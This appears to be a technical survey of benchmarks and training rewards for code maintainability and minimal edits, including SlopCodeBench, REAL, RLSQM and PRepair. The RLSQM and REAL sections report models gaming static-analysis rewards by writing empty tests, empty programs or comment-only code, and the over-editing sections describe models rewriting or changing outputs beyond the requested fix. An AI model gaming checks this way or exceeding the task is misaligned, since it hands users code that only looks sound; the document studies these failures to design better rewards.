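Maintainability matters over years, so two steps are a short test of it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents repeatedly extend their own programs. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 checkpoints, three to eight per problem. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives a new specification and its own previous code, but not the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the internal structure, and it never sees the tests.

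One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. The first checkpoint requires support only for Python files, and later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic fixes, and then Go, Rust and Java. An agent that hard-codes Python into every function at the start has to rework them all at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. Erosion is the concentration of complexity in functions that are already complex. Each function has a mass:

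mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with cyclomatic complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

In one run, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. Its complexity rose from 13 to 92, and its mass from 80 to 1,425. If the rest of the program had stayed at twenty functions, each with 16 lines, a complexity of 4 and a mass of 16, erosion would have risen from 0.20 to 0.82.

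Verbosity is the share of lines that are either copies of other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a loop that rebuilds a list for no purpose:

verbosity = lines that are duplicated or match a pattern ÷ all lines

None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. These counts are strict because a model that makes a mistake at an early checkpoint also fails any later checkpoint that repeats the same tests. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled from the first to the last.

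Software that people write also decays, so Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits (recorded changes) from each. Verbosity averaged 0.19 in the repositories and 0.44 in the agents' code, while erosion averaged 0.34 in the repositories and 0.68 in the agents' code. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the repositories. Per step, verbosity grew about seven times as fast in the agents' code as in the repositories, and erosion five times as fast.

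The comparison of levels seems sound, because hobby projects and very popular ones had similar averages. The comparison of speeds is weaker, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature while a commit may change only a few lines. A high score can also result from a deliberate design choice. The widely used `transformers` library has a verbosity of 0.45, about the same as the agents' code, because it has a separate implementation for each family of models.

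Instructions to write better code improved quality but did little to slow its decline across checkpoints. One prompt told agents to avoid habits such as needless checks, heavy nesting and variables used only once. With it, GPT 5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Of two other models, one had a pass rate 1.5 points lower with the prompt and the other had no loss. Quality still generally worsened at about the same rate from one checkpoint to the next, although GPT 5.4's improved. The prompt names some of the habits that the verbosity patterns detect, which probably makes the result look better than it is. In Kadam's experiments on single-attempt tasks, quality instructions increased the number of maintainability warnings on all four models.

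Erosion and verbosity are static scores, so the benchmark's results can also show whether they matter for the next change. Erosion at one checkpoint had a correlation of only 0.167 with the agent's cost at the next, and practically zero with the next pass rate. Line count correlated more strongly with both, at 0.502 for cost and −0.212 for pass rate. Part of that is probably because programs get longer and tasks get harder as a problem goes on. Even so, these results give little reason to think that an eroded program is harder for an agent to extend than an equally long one that is not eroded.

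### Following a real project's history

*SWE-CI* uses 100 stretches of real development from 68 Python repositories, averaging 233 days and 71 commits. Two agents start with the code from the beginning of a stretch and have up to 20 rounds to make it pass the tests from the end. In each round, one agent studies the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, and the other implements them without running any tests.

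Chen and colleagues score every round by its progress. If the old version passes 100 tests and the new one passes 150, an agent that reaches 125 gets 0.5. An agent that falls below the starting point, to 90, gets −0.1, because it has lost a tenth of the tests that passed originally. The final score, called EvoScore, is a weighted average of these values aᵢ over N rounds:

EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺa_N) ÷ (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

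With γ above 1, later rounds count for more. Progress of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 over three rounds and progress of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 both average 0.6, but with γ = 2 the declining agent scores 0.51 and the improving one 0.69. This weighting is meant to penalize shortcuts that reduce an agent's progress in later rounds.

Most of the 20 models broke a previously passing test at some point in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two, both Claude Opus models, avoided this in more than half of the tasks.

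EvoScore depends on maintainability only indirectly. A model good enough to work with messy code will score well however much mess it makes, and the later rounds are also harder because the easy requirements come first. Orlanski and colleagues object to deriving the requirements from the tests. They also object that in benchmarks of this kind the agent starts from a structure that people designed, so it never has to deal with the consequences of its own early decisions. But most professional work starts from somebody else's code, and *SWE-CI* is closer to that than SlopCodeBench is.

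### Cost, delay and validity as a reward

A static score can usually be computed within seconds of a rollout ending, but measuring a later change takes another agent run. In SlopCodeBench, the fairly cheap GPT 5.4 Mini averaged 6.2 minutes and $0.45 per checkpoint. At that rate, one follow-up task for each of 512 rollouts would add about $230 and 53 hours of agent time to every training step. The runs could happen in parallel, but each would give only one noisy result.

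Longer sequences would measure maintainability more fully but make it harder to assign credit. A failure at the sixth checkpoint could come from a decision made at any of the previous five. Waiting to see whether developers keep the code in a real project takes even longer. A trainer could make credit assignment easier by giving every rollout in a GRPO group the same follow-up task and the same agent, much as Patel and colleagues do, so that only the inherited code differs.

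Measuring later changes comes much closer to the standard's definition, and it is harder to game. Removing line breaks would raise the maintainability index without helping the next agent. A model might still learn which follow-up tasks to expect and build in support for them, so the tasks would have to vary. The larger doubt is who the intended maintainers are. None of these three benchmarks had people make the later changes, and code that suits an agent may not suit a person. The evidence about people comes mostly from students reading short snippets of code.

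Experiments with later changes are expensive, so they may be more useful for choosing static scores than as rewards. In the experiments so far, simple signals have been better predictors. Line count predicted an agent's later costs better than erosion did, and altered error handling predicted its failures better than any of the complexity formulas.

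## Rewarding maintainability with static analysis

Static scores are weak predictors of later maintenance work, but an analyser can check a short program in under a second, so several research groups have trained models on its findings anyway. A training step with such a reward works like this:

1. The model writes a program for a task.
2. The trainer runs a static analyser on the program. The analyser returns a list of findings, for example an unused variable on line 4 and a function with no declared return type on line 9.
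3. A formula converts the list into a quality score.
4. The trainer runs the tests and combines their result with the quality score.
5. GRPO or a similar method adjusts the model's weights, just as it would with a reward from tests alone.

The third step can use either a strict formula or one that counts findings. The strict formula gives 1 to a program with no findings and 0 to every other program. It needs no weights, but it scores a program with one finding the same as a program with thirty, so a model whose attempts all have findings learns nothing from the quality score. A formula that counts findings can distinguish these attempts, but somebody has to decide how many missing comments are as bad as one silently ignored error.

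Researchers first used compilers to provide static analysis rewards. In *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (2023), a compiler checks the unfinished program after each token the model writes. The purpose was to avoid errors, and researchers began rewarding maintainability later.

### RLSQM: static checks on generated tests

In *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation*, Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write unit tests that are easier to maintain. They call the method reinforcement learning from static quality metrics (RLSQM). No other tests check the ones the model writes.

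The researchers define a maintainable test as one that contains at least one assertion (a statement that checks a result) and calls the method it is meant to test. It does not repeat the same assertion twice in a row, and it has no branches or exception handling. They also looked at comments and descriptive names. OpenAI's Codex, an early coding model, often broke these conventions. Of its tests for 62,103 C# methods from 82 open-source projects, 31% had no assertion and 37% never called the method they were meant to test.

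A test's score for a single property is −1 if the test has a syntax error, 0 if the syntax is valid but the property is missing, and 1 if the test has the property. For several properties, the trainer adds the scores. Steenhoek and colleagues trained a second model to predict this score and used the prediction as the reward, partly because a model can score a code fragment that the analyser cannot parse. They then updated Codex with proximal policy optimization (PPO), one of the older methods that estimate how much reward an attempt should earn.

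Their best model was rewarded both for calling the right method and for avoiding branches and exception handling. On methods from projects it had not seen in training, 96.5% of its tests contained an assertion and 90.8% called the right method, gains of 23.2 and 17.9 percentage points over the original Codex. Its syntax was valid 99.6% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4, but GPT-4 wrote more comments and more descriptive names.

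Steenhoek and colleagues left it to later work to measure whether the generated tests compile, pass or exercise much of the code. That is a serious gap, as this test shows:

```csharp
[TestMethod]
public void TestAdd()
{
    var calculator = new Calculator();
    Assert.IsNotNull(calculator.Add(2, 3));
}
```

The test has an assertion, calls the right method, repeats nothing and has no branches, so it gets full marks on all four properties. But `Add` returns an integer, which is never null, so the test would pass even if `Add` returned 6.

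Training the original Codex directly on these rewards was unstable. The model began to repeat assertions or comments, or to write empty tests. An empty test has valid syntax and contains no repeated assertions or branches, so it earns the full reward for avoiding either one. To fix this, the team fine-tuned Codex on good examples first, and then kept the version with the best overall quality, including on properties that the reward didn't measure.

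Rewarding one property also affected others. Rewarding calls to the right method produced more assertions than rewarding assertions directly, probably because about a third of those calls appear inside an assertion. Rewarding all four main properties at once worked less well than rewarding some pairs of them.

### A weighted quality score in GRPO

*Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (Robeyns and Aitchison, 2025) defines quality much more broadly. Its analyser combines existing tools, including Pylint and the type checker MyPy, with custom checks. For maintainability, it looks for complex functions, unused code, functions with too many arguments, very large files, missing documentation and poor names. It also checks security, performance and reliability. One of these checks looks for empty or overly broad `except` clauses, so the `load_prices` function would score lower.

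Each finding has a weight, from 0.5 for a point of information through 1 (low), 2.5 (medium) and 5 (high) to 10 for a critical fault. If W is the sum of the weights, then:

quality = 1 ÷ (1 + W)

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × share of tests passed + 0.5 × quality

The format score only checks that the answer contains one properly formed block of code.

Because half the reward is for quality, an empty program can get a higher reward than one that passes every test. If the format check accepts an empty block and the analyser finds nothing in it, the reward is 0.2 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.7. A program that passes every test but has one medium finding has a quality of 1 ÷ 3.5, or about 0.29, so its reward is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.14 = 0.64. Any fully working program with W above 1.5 gets a lower reward than the empty one.

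Robeyns and Aitchison report no such collapse. Their models wrote short programs with few findings, and even without the quality reward the average quality score was between 0.77 and 0.86. A score of 0.77 corresponds to a W of 0.3, at which working code earns far more than an empty block. But W is a total that is not adjusted for program length, so the formula would be riskier for long programs.

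Three small models were trained on 200 Python problems generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro, because standard benchmark problems were too simple to show differences in code quality. Each model had a control version trained without the quality term.

| Model | Quality score, control | Quality score, with quality reward | Tests passed, control | Tests passed, with quality reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 56.7% | 69.0% |
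| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 30.5% | 21.7% |

The paper concludes that quality improved without any loss of correctness. That holds for Qwen and Llama, but OLMo lost almost nine points.

To check for reward hacking, Robeyns and Aitchison showed human experts 159 pairs of programs from the two Qwen models, without saying which model wrote which, and asked which program was higher quality. The experts chose the one from the quality-trained model 78.6% of the time. This is better evidence than a higher analyser score, because the experts were free to disagree with the analyser. However, Qwen is also the model whose correctness rose by 12 points, so the experts may partly have preferred code that worked. They also only read the code and didn't have to change it.

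### REAL: a type checker and unit tests

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, present a system called REAL, which uses the strict kind of formula:

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

Quality is 1 if the analyser finds no issues and 0 otherwise, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The paper describes the combination as an average, which corresponds to an α of 0.5. A program that does not run gets −1. The system has separate analysers for security and maintainability, and updates the model with PPO.

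The maintainability analyser is MyPy, so maintainability here mainly means correct and complete type annotations. In the paper's example, a temperature-conversion function declares its input as text but multiplies it by 9/5. MyPy reports this mismatch and the missing return type. The mismatch is a bug, while the missing return type is a gap in documentation, which can help a maintainer. MyPy does not measure nesting or duplication. The nested, flat and one-expression versions of the delivery-charge function would all fail this check because none has annotations, and all three would pass if their first line became `def charge(order: Any) -> int:`. The annotation `Any` makes MyPy accept every use of `order` and gives the reader no information about its type.

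Yao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 2,038 programming puzzles and tested them on another 519. The solutions are short, about 150 tokens on average. They also trained models with only the test reward and with only the MyPy reward to see what each contributes.

| Model and reward | Passes all tests | No MyPy findings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, no further training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
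| 0.5B, tests only | 25.1% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| 0.5B, MyPy only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.5B, tests and MyPy | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 7B, no further training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| 7B, tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| 7B, MyPy only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| 7B, tests and MyPy | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

REAL also did better than two simpler methods. Asking the 7B model for maintainable code raised the share of programs with no MyPy findings to only 23.1%. Fine-tuning it on clean solutions raised this share to 86.9%, but only 52.6% of the programs passed their tests.

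Training on quality alone can fail completely. In early experiments on a security dataset, the model learned to write empty programs or only comments, which got perfect scores because they contained no code for the analyser to fault. The 0.5B model in the table may have done something similar, since its programs almost always passed MyPy but almost never worked. The 7B model lost only 2.5 points of correctness under the same reward, perhaps because it could add annotations without changing the rest of the program. Adding the tests to the reward raised its pass rate by ten points.

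The 7B model passed 66.7% of the puzzles with or without the MyPy term, so the term did not reduce correctness. But a quality left out of the reward can get worse during training. On a set of database tasks, training the 7B model on tests alone reduced the share of its programs with no detected injection flaws from 88% to 6%.

The tests still leave an incentive to write trivial code on some tasks. With equal weights, an empty program that runs without error earns 0.5. If a task is so hard that none of the model's attempts passes any test, no attempt can earn more than that. A gate, which counts quality only after the tests pass, would remove this incentive.

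MyPy both supplied the reward and measured the share of programs with no findings, so the rise in that share from 15.8% to 92.3% mainly shows that the model learned to satisfy MyPy. A single missing annotation fails a program, so much of the rise could come from the model starting to write annotations.

### Defects that an analyser misses

Suppose the membership program from the earlier example already has a function for cleaning up email addresses. A model that is fixing the import doesn't look for it and writes another:

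```python
# Already in contacts.py
def normalize_email(address: str) -> str:
    return address.strip().lower()

# New, in members.py
def clean_address(value: str) -> str:
    return value.strip().lower()
```

The new function has a clear name, complete annotations and no branches. MyPy reports no errors, and a linter would at most flag a missing comment. A year later, somebody changes `normalize_email` to also remove dots from Gmail addresses, and Ann's two spellings become duplicates again because the import still uses the old rule. An analyser that checks only the new file cannot detect this problem. A duplication detector that scans the whole repository might, but such tools usually ignore very short matches and can miss a function that does the same job with different code.

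Models do write redundant helpers. Kadam cites a study in which GPT-3.5, without access to the relevant parts of the repository, wrote new functions instead of reusing any of the existing ones. Current agents can search a repository, but none of the three rewards above would encourage them to. REAL and the GRPO study trained on stand-alone problems, which had no existing helpers to reuse.

An analyser can also fail to detect that useful code is missing. In another study that Kadam cites, a model repeatedly revised programs, and static analysis determined whether each revision was accepted. Hidden security problems were more common with this check (20.8%) than without it (12.5%), because the rules did not detect when the model removed defensive code. In a third study, human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed the analyser's checks.

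### Comparing methods at an equal budget

Kadam's October 2026 review covers 628 studies of ways to improve generated code. Only 70 measured a quality other than correctness and the one they were trying to improve. Of the 124 studies that trained models, 15 did. Readers therefore usually can't tell whether a method that reduced security warnings also made the code harder to read.

Many studies also compare an elaborate method that uses several answers from the model with a baseline that uses only one. Kadam instead compared nine techniques with best-of-n sampling, a simple alternative that used the same number of model calls. The model writes n answers, a program discards those that fail the example tests in the task, and an analyser picks the remaining answer with the lowest weighted total of findings.

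At four calls, best-of-n did as well as or better than each alternative in 13 to 16 of the 16 combinations of model and measure. Kadam compared it with quality instructions, planning, self-criticism, a second model as reviewer, and retrieval of style guides, using four models and four measures that the ranking didn't use: cognitive complexity, a model judge's score, and two security benchmarks that run the code.

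Two approaches based on analysers did produce far fewer findings. One was a loop that shows the analyser's findings to the model and asks for a revision. The other was GRPO with a reward modelled on REAL's, which required passing tests and no findings. These are the results for Gemma 4 31B:

| Method | Analyser findings per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity per function | Model judge's score (1–5) |
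|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 |
| Best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 |
| Analyser loop | 10.2 | 9.0 | 3.94 |
| GRPO, then best of four | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 |

The loop roughly halved the number of findings compared with best-of-four, but the judge scored its code lower for all four models. The GRPO model had a third fewer findings than best-of-four, but the differences in complexity and judge score were within the margin of error. On a second Gemma model, GRPO raised the judge's score slightly, from 4.27 to 4.44. People who rated a sample of the code saw no clear difference between GRPO and best-of-four. The gap was 0.07 points on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.26.

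Across the 440 programs that Kadam rated by hand, those with more analyser findings tended to get lower ratings, with a strong correlation of −0.81. A measure can evidently track quality well across ordinary code and still become a poor guide after a model has been trained to optimise it. The model can remove the findings that are easiest to remove, which may not be the ones that make code hard to maintain.

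The effect of GRPO on correctness is less clear. After GRPO, the 31B model passed 88.3% of the problems in HumanEval+, an old benchmark of short functions, while the original model passed 96.1% with one answer per problem. The original model may have seen these problems before, which would exaggerate the drop. Kadam found no detectable loss on problems from programming contests held after the models' training data ended.

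Of the 66 published techniques that Kadam reran on the 31B model, only one beat best-of-n on its main target by more than the margin of error, and chance alone would produce about two such wins. Best-of-n is a slightly harsh standard for training methods, because best-of-four quadruples the compute for every request, while training happens once. A trained model that matched best-of-four with a single answer would therefore be a success. Most of the trained models in this comparison answered in one call. Seven of the ten improved every measure of their target relative to one answer from the original model, but only three also beat best-of-two, and these counts ignore the margins of error.

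The review is a preprint by a single author, Kadam, whose company paid for the work. Kadam discloses that Claude Opus 5.5 screened the studies and extracted their data, and that language models helped draft the text. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the generated code and was one of the models under test. Kadam reviewed the model's decisions and added a judge from another developer, which also gave the analyser loop lower scores than best-of-n on most models. The other human raters were Kadam's colleagues. The individual figures need independent confirmation, but the main pattern is more credible because it recurs across models and measures.

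### An independent measure of success

To show that an analyser reward makes code more maintainable, researchers need a measure that does not depend on the analyser's rules. Using a different analyser may not be enough, because many of these tools look for the same patterns. The measure should count only programs that work, since empty programs look clean. Researchers should also compare the trained model with the original model under best-of-n sampling, using the same analyser to rank the samples, to check whether training achieves more than a few extra samples would.

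The most convincing evaluation would measure how hard the code is to change later. Researchers could train one model on tests alone and another on tests plus a static analyser, give both the same repository tasks, and keep the pairs in which both solutions pass hidden tests. Developers or agents who don't know which model wrote the code would then make the same further change to each solution, and researchers would compare how often they succeed, how long they take and what they break. Patel and colleagues have already done much the same with human and model-written functions. A simpler study would repeat Robeyns and Aitchison's blind comparison using only pairs in which both programs pass the same tests, which would at least separate the experts' view of quality from their preference for working code.

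## Measuring and rewarding small diffs

A static analyser scores only the finished program, so its score doesn't measure how much of the code the model changed. A reviewer, however, has to read every changed line. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) cites older studies in which larger changes took longer to review and contained more defects. Larger changes are often made for harder tasks, so their size may not cause the defects. But a rewrite can alter behaviour that no test checks.

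Rewriting code instead of editing it can also discard parts of the original that were right. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a function that should round halves away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15 and −14.5 becomes −15. The buggy version handled positive and negative halves separately but rounded both the wrong way. Swapping `ceil` and `floor` on two lines fixes it. A model trained only on correctness rewrote the whole function instead. Its version no longer treated the two cases separately and still rounded −14.5 to −14.

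Even when a rewrite works, it may alter more code than the task required. Researchers call this over-editing.

### Counting lines and tokens

Take a function that adds up prices but starts the total at 1, when it should start at 0:

```python
def total_price(prices):
    total = 1
    for price in prices:
        total += price
    return total
```

The smallest fix replaces the `1` with a `0`. A model might submit this instead:

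```python
def total_price(prices):
    if prices == []:
        return 0
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total += price
    return total
```

The added check is useless because the corrected loop already gives 0 for an empty list. A third fix replaces the whole body with `return sum(prices)`.

The simplest measure of a diff is the number of lines it adds and removes, which is also what a reviewer sees. It counts a one-character correction the same as a completely rewritten line. Token edit distance is finer. It is the smallest number of tokens that somebody would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other. The tokens here are the symbols of the programming language, such as names, numbers and brackets. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, divide this number by the length of the longer version and compare the result with the smallest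 known fix:

normalised distance = token edits ÷ tokens in the longer version

excess edit distance = distance from the faulty code to the model's fix − distance from the faulty code to the smallest known fix

The faulty body has 13 tokens, and the smallest fix changes one, so its distance is 1 ÷ 13, or 0.08. The fix with the useless check also adds eight tokens, so it needs nine edits and has 21 tokens, a distance of 9 ÷ 21, or 0.43. Its excess over the smallest fix is 0.35.

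| Fix | Lines added / removed | Token edits | Normalised distance | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `0` instead of `1` | 1 / 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0 |
| With the useless check | 3 / 1 | 9 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| `return sum(prices)` | 1 / 4 | 12 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Many reviewers would like the last version best, although it has by far the largest excess. The measure shows only how much code changed, so it cannot distinguish an improvement from a pointless rewrite. It also depends on the length of the function. In a function of 110 tokens, the same useless check would have an excess of only 0.07, although a reviewer would have just as much extra code to read. Any one-token change to `total_price` has an excess of zero, including one that wrongly starts the total at 2, so the measure makes sense only for fixes that pass their tests.

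### How much models over-edit

A researcher must know the smallest fix to calculate excess distance. Zhu and colleagues took 400 Python problems with correct solutions from BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks with tests, and broke each solution in one or two places. For instance, they changed `<` to `<=` or shifted the end of a loop by one. They kept a broken program only if it failed its tests. Reversing these changes gives a known small fix. It needs a single token edit in half of the tasks and never touches more than two lines. The functions average about ten executable lines.

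One task could be fixed by correcting a single line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 that validated the input, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix.

The study covers 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Each model received the same request with and without the instruction to "keep as much of the original code as possible". The table gives some results for models without extended reasoning. Pass@1 is the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt, and excess distance is an average over the fixes that passed.

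| Model | Pass@1 | Excess distance | Pass@1, with clause | Excess distance, with clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 93.2% | 0.056 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.0% | 0.152 | 88.5% | 0.080 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 83.5% | 0.157 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 0.275 | 77.0% | 0.210 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.327 | 78.2% | 0.285 |
| Average of all 50 settings | 81.5% | 0.195 | 83.7% | 0.131 |

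Zhu and colleagues stress that a model can fix many bugs and still over-edit, as GPT-5.5 does. In their full results, though, the models that fix the most bugs make the smallest changes. All ten settings with a pass@1 of at least 87% had an excess below 0.12, and all seven settings below 75% had an excess above 0.26. Perhaps better models find the bug and don't need to rewrite the code around it. Rewriting may also introduce new bugs, which would explain why the extra clause raised pass@1 in 40 of the 50 settings. More reasoning did not reliably reduce over-editing.

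To see what models add, the researchers had GPT-5.5 label 530 working fixes whose excess was at least 0.5. A fix could have several labels.

- In 64% of them, the model added broad validation, checks or fallbacks.
- In 63%, it solved the task again in a different way.
- In 35%, it changed the function's outputs or side effects. One function was supposed to write separate records on separate lines, and GPT-5.5 made it write a single JSON array.
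- In 24%, it added features nobody had requested, such as extra lines and labels on a plot.
- In 3%, it added backup resources or hard-coded data.

Changed outputs are the most worrying of these because they can break other code and the tests did not catch them. Five models agreed only moderately on this label, so its share is less certain than those of the other labels.

Human judgements support the measure. Three developers compared 100 pairs of working fixes without knowing which models had written them. When a majority found one fix easier to review, it was the one with the smaller excess 94.8% of the time. Added cognitive complexity matched their choice only 72.7% of the time. But an annotator who checked 100 working fixes with a high excess found that 17 were valid alternative repairs with nothing unnecessary in them. A reward based on excess distance would penalise those too.

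The extra clause cut the average excess by a third, and stricter wording can reduce it further. When Zhu and colleagues told the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 to change at most three lines, its excess fell from 0.123 to 0.024 and its pass@1 barely changed. The original request may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because it asks the model to "fix and complete" the function, and some models may have interpreted "complete" as a request to add things.

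Prompting has been less reliable elsewhere. Ke and colleagues asked GPT-4 for minimal changes to faulty programs in Verilog, a language for designing circuits. GPT-4's changes became smaller, but its pass@1 fell from 69.5% to 56.0%. Goel and colleagues cite a study of whole repositories in which such prompts barely helped.

### Training on edit distance

Zhu and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to make smaller fixes. They damaged 4,141 correct programs in one to ten places each and compared four ways of learning from them. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the known smallest fixes. Rejection-sampled fine-tuning had the model write eight fixes per program and trained it on the three smallest that worked. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used pairs of working fixes and trained the model to prefer the smallest over the largest. The fourth method was reinforcement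 learning, similar to GRPO, with 16 rollouts per program and this reward:

reward = 0.1 − excess edit distance, if the fix passes its tests

reward = −0.2, if it fails

They tested the models on the kinds of bug used in training and on 20 new kinds, such as `min` in place of `max`. They also measured general ability on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, where the untrained model scored 32.6%.

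| Method | Pass@1, familiar bugs | Excess, familiar bugs | Pass@1, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | Contest problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 93.2% | 0.002 | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Rejection-sampled | 78.2% | 0.100 | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 75.2% | 0.021 | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 0.046 | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The supervised model seems to have learned to undo the particular kinds of bugs it had seen. It solved fewer than half of the tasks with new kinds of bugs, and it lost almost half of its ability on contest problems. Of the three methods that still worked on new bugs, reinforcement learning made the smallest edits, and it was the only one that did not reduce general ability.

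The table has no figures for the untrained model on these bugs. In a second experiment with exactly one bug per program, the untrained model had a pass@1 of 74.5% and an excess of 0.089. Reinforcement learning left pass@1 nearly unchanged at 75.3% and cut the excess to 0.024, while DPO reduced pass@1 to 64.0%.

When the reward was for correctness alone, pass@1 on new bugs was 73.5% and the excess was 0.189, nearly four times as large as with the full reward. A reward for edit distance alone gave 77.5% and 0.070. Zhu and colleagues attribute this surprisingly good result to how they built the data, since a correct solution in these tasks is one with minimal edits. That would not hold in ordinary work, where the smallest possible edit is to return the code unchanged. Adding cognitive complexity to the reward raised the excess to 0.151, and the model's fixes added even more complexity than with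 the correctness reward. The researchers suspect that the complexity score is too coarse for such small repairs.

The reward also has an odd property, which the `total_price` fixes illustrate:

| Attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| `0` instead of `1` | 0.10 |
| With the useless check | −0.25 |
| `return sum(prices)` | −0.75 |
| Any fix that fails its tests | −0.20 |

The fix with the useless check works, but its excess of 0.35 gives it a lower reward than a fix that fails. This happens to any working fix with an excess above 0.3. If a group contains this fix and three failures, the mean reward is −0.2125, so training discourages the only attempt that worked and makes the failures more likely. Edits of this size aren't rare for a model that over-edits. GPT-5.4's working fixes had an average excess of 0.327 when it wasn't asked to preserve the code.

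It apparently did little harm in this experiment, because every training program had a small fix and the model could find it often enough. On harder tasks, a model may first succeed with a clumsy rewrite and only later learn to make a neat fix, and this reward could stop it from getting that far. Giving failures a lower score would prevent this. Excess distance is always below 1, so a score of −0.9 for failures would keep every working fix ahead of them. Differences between working fixes would then have less weight in groups that also contain failures. As another safeguard, the program-repair system described in *BoostAPR* (2026) uses a penalty that grows with the size of the edit only up to a fixed maximum.

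Zhu and colleagues also tested the trained models on single-method bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects. The 4B model's average edit shrank from 51.9 tokens to 35.3, and its excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060. The average edit of a 14B model trained the same way shrank from 40.3 tokens to 34.5. The preference for small edits therefore carried over to a new language and to real rather than planted bugs. However, the 4B model fixed only 7.0% of these bugs (7.4% before training) and the 14B model 14.5% (14.9% before), so the edit sizes come from a small share of easy cases.

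### Penalising large edits only when the model mostly succeeds

Ke and colleagues began by training models with GRPO on correctness alone and measuring the size of the fixes as training went on. Their measure, edit cost, uses lines:

edit cost = lines inserted, deleted or replaced ÷ lines in the faulty program

The models fixed more and more bugs, but edit cost also rose, eventually passing 0.6. Ke and colleagues conclude that the models were rewriting most of the program and sometimes arriving at a correct one, rather than learning to find the fault.

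Their method, PRepair, has two parts. The model first makes its own training data by putting bugs into correct programs. It writes 32 faulty versions of each program, and the researchers keep four that differ as much as possible from one another. The model then learns to repair them with a modified form of GRPO. The trainer applies an edit penalty to a group only if at least 80% of its attempts are correct. With eight attempts per group, this means at least seven. Within such a group, each correct attempt gets:

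penalty = σ((its edit cost − mean edit cost of the correct attempts) ÷ their standard deviation)

reward = 1 − 0.05 × penalty

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, so a correct attempt always scores above 0.95. An incorrect one scores 0, so a working rewrite can never score below a failure, as it could under the previous reward. The method also doesn't require knowing the smallest fix, because it compares the attempts only with one another.

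Suppose all eight attempts to fix a ten-line program succeed. Seven change one line, for an edit cost of 0.1, and the eighth changes eight lines, for an edit cost of 0.8. The penalties are about 0.41 and 0.93, so the rewards are 0.980 and 0.953. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns this small difference into advantages of +0.38 for each small fix and −2.65 for the large one. This magnification is dangerous when quality scores are noisy, but it is useful here because changed lines can be counted exactly. If one of the small fixes had failed, that failure would cause most of the variation in rewards, and the large fix would get +0.31 compared with +0.39 for each remaining small one.

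The method gets most of its signal from tasks that the model already solves nearly every time, which many trainers throw away.

Ke and colleagues measure success with fix@1, the share of single attempts that pass the tests with an edit cost no higher than that of the reference fix. In `total_price`, the version with the useless check would count towards pass@1 but not fix@1, because it changes three lines where one is enough. These are the results for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder:

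| Model and training | Python pass@1 | Python fix@1 | Verilog pass@1 | Verilog fix@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 53.8% | 33.7% | 45.9% | 34.1% |
| 3B, correctness only | 80.5% | 34.3% | 47.9% | 18.6% |
| 3B, with edit penalty | 79.1% | 68.0% | 52.6% | 37.4% |
| 7B, before training | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| 7B, correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| 7B, with edit penalty | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

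After correctness-only training, the 7B model repaired more Verilog programs than before, but only about one in eight of its working repairs was as small as the reference. With the penalty, nearly all were, and pass@1 did not fall. Only the 3B model on Python lost correctness compared with the correctness-only version, by about 1.5 points.

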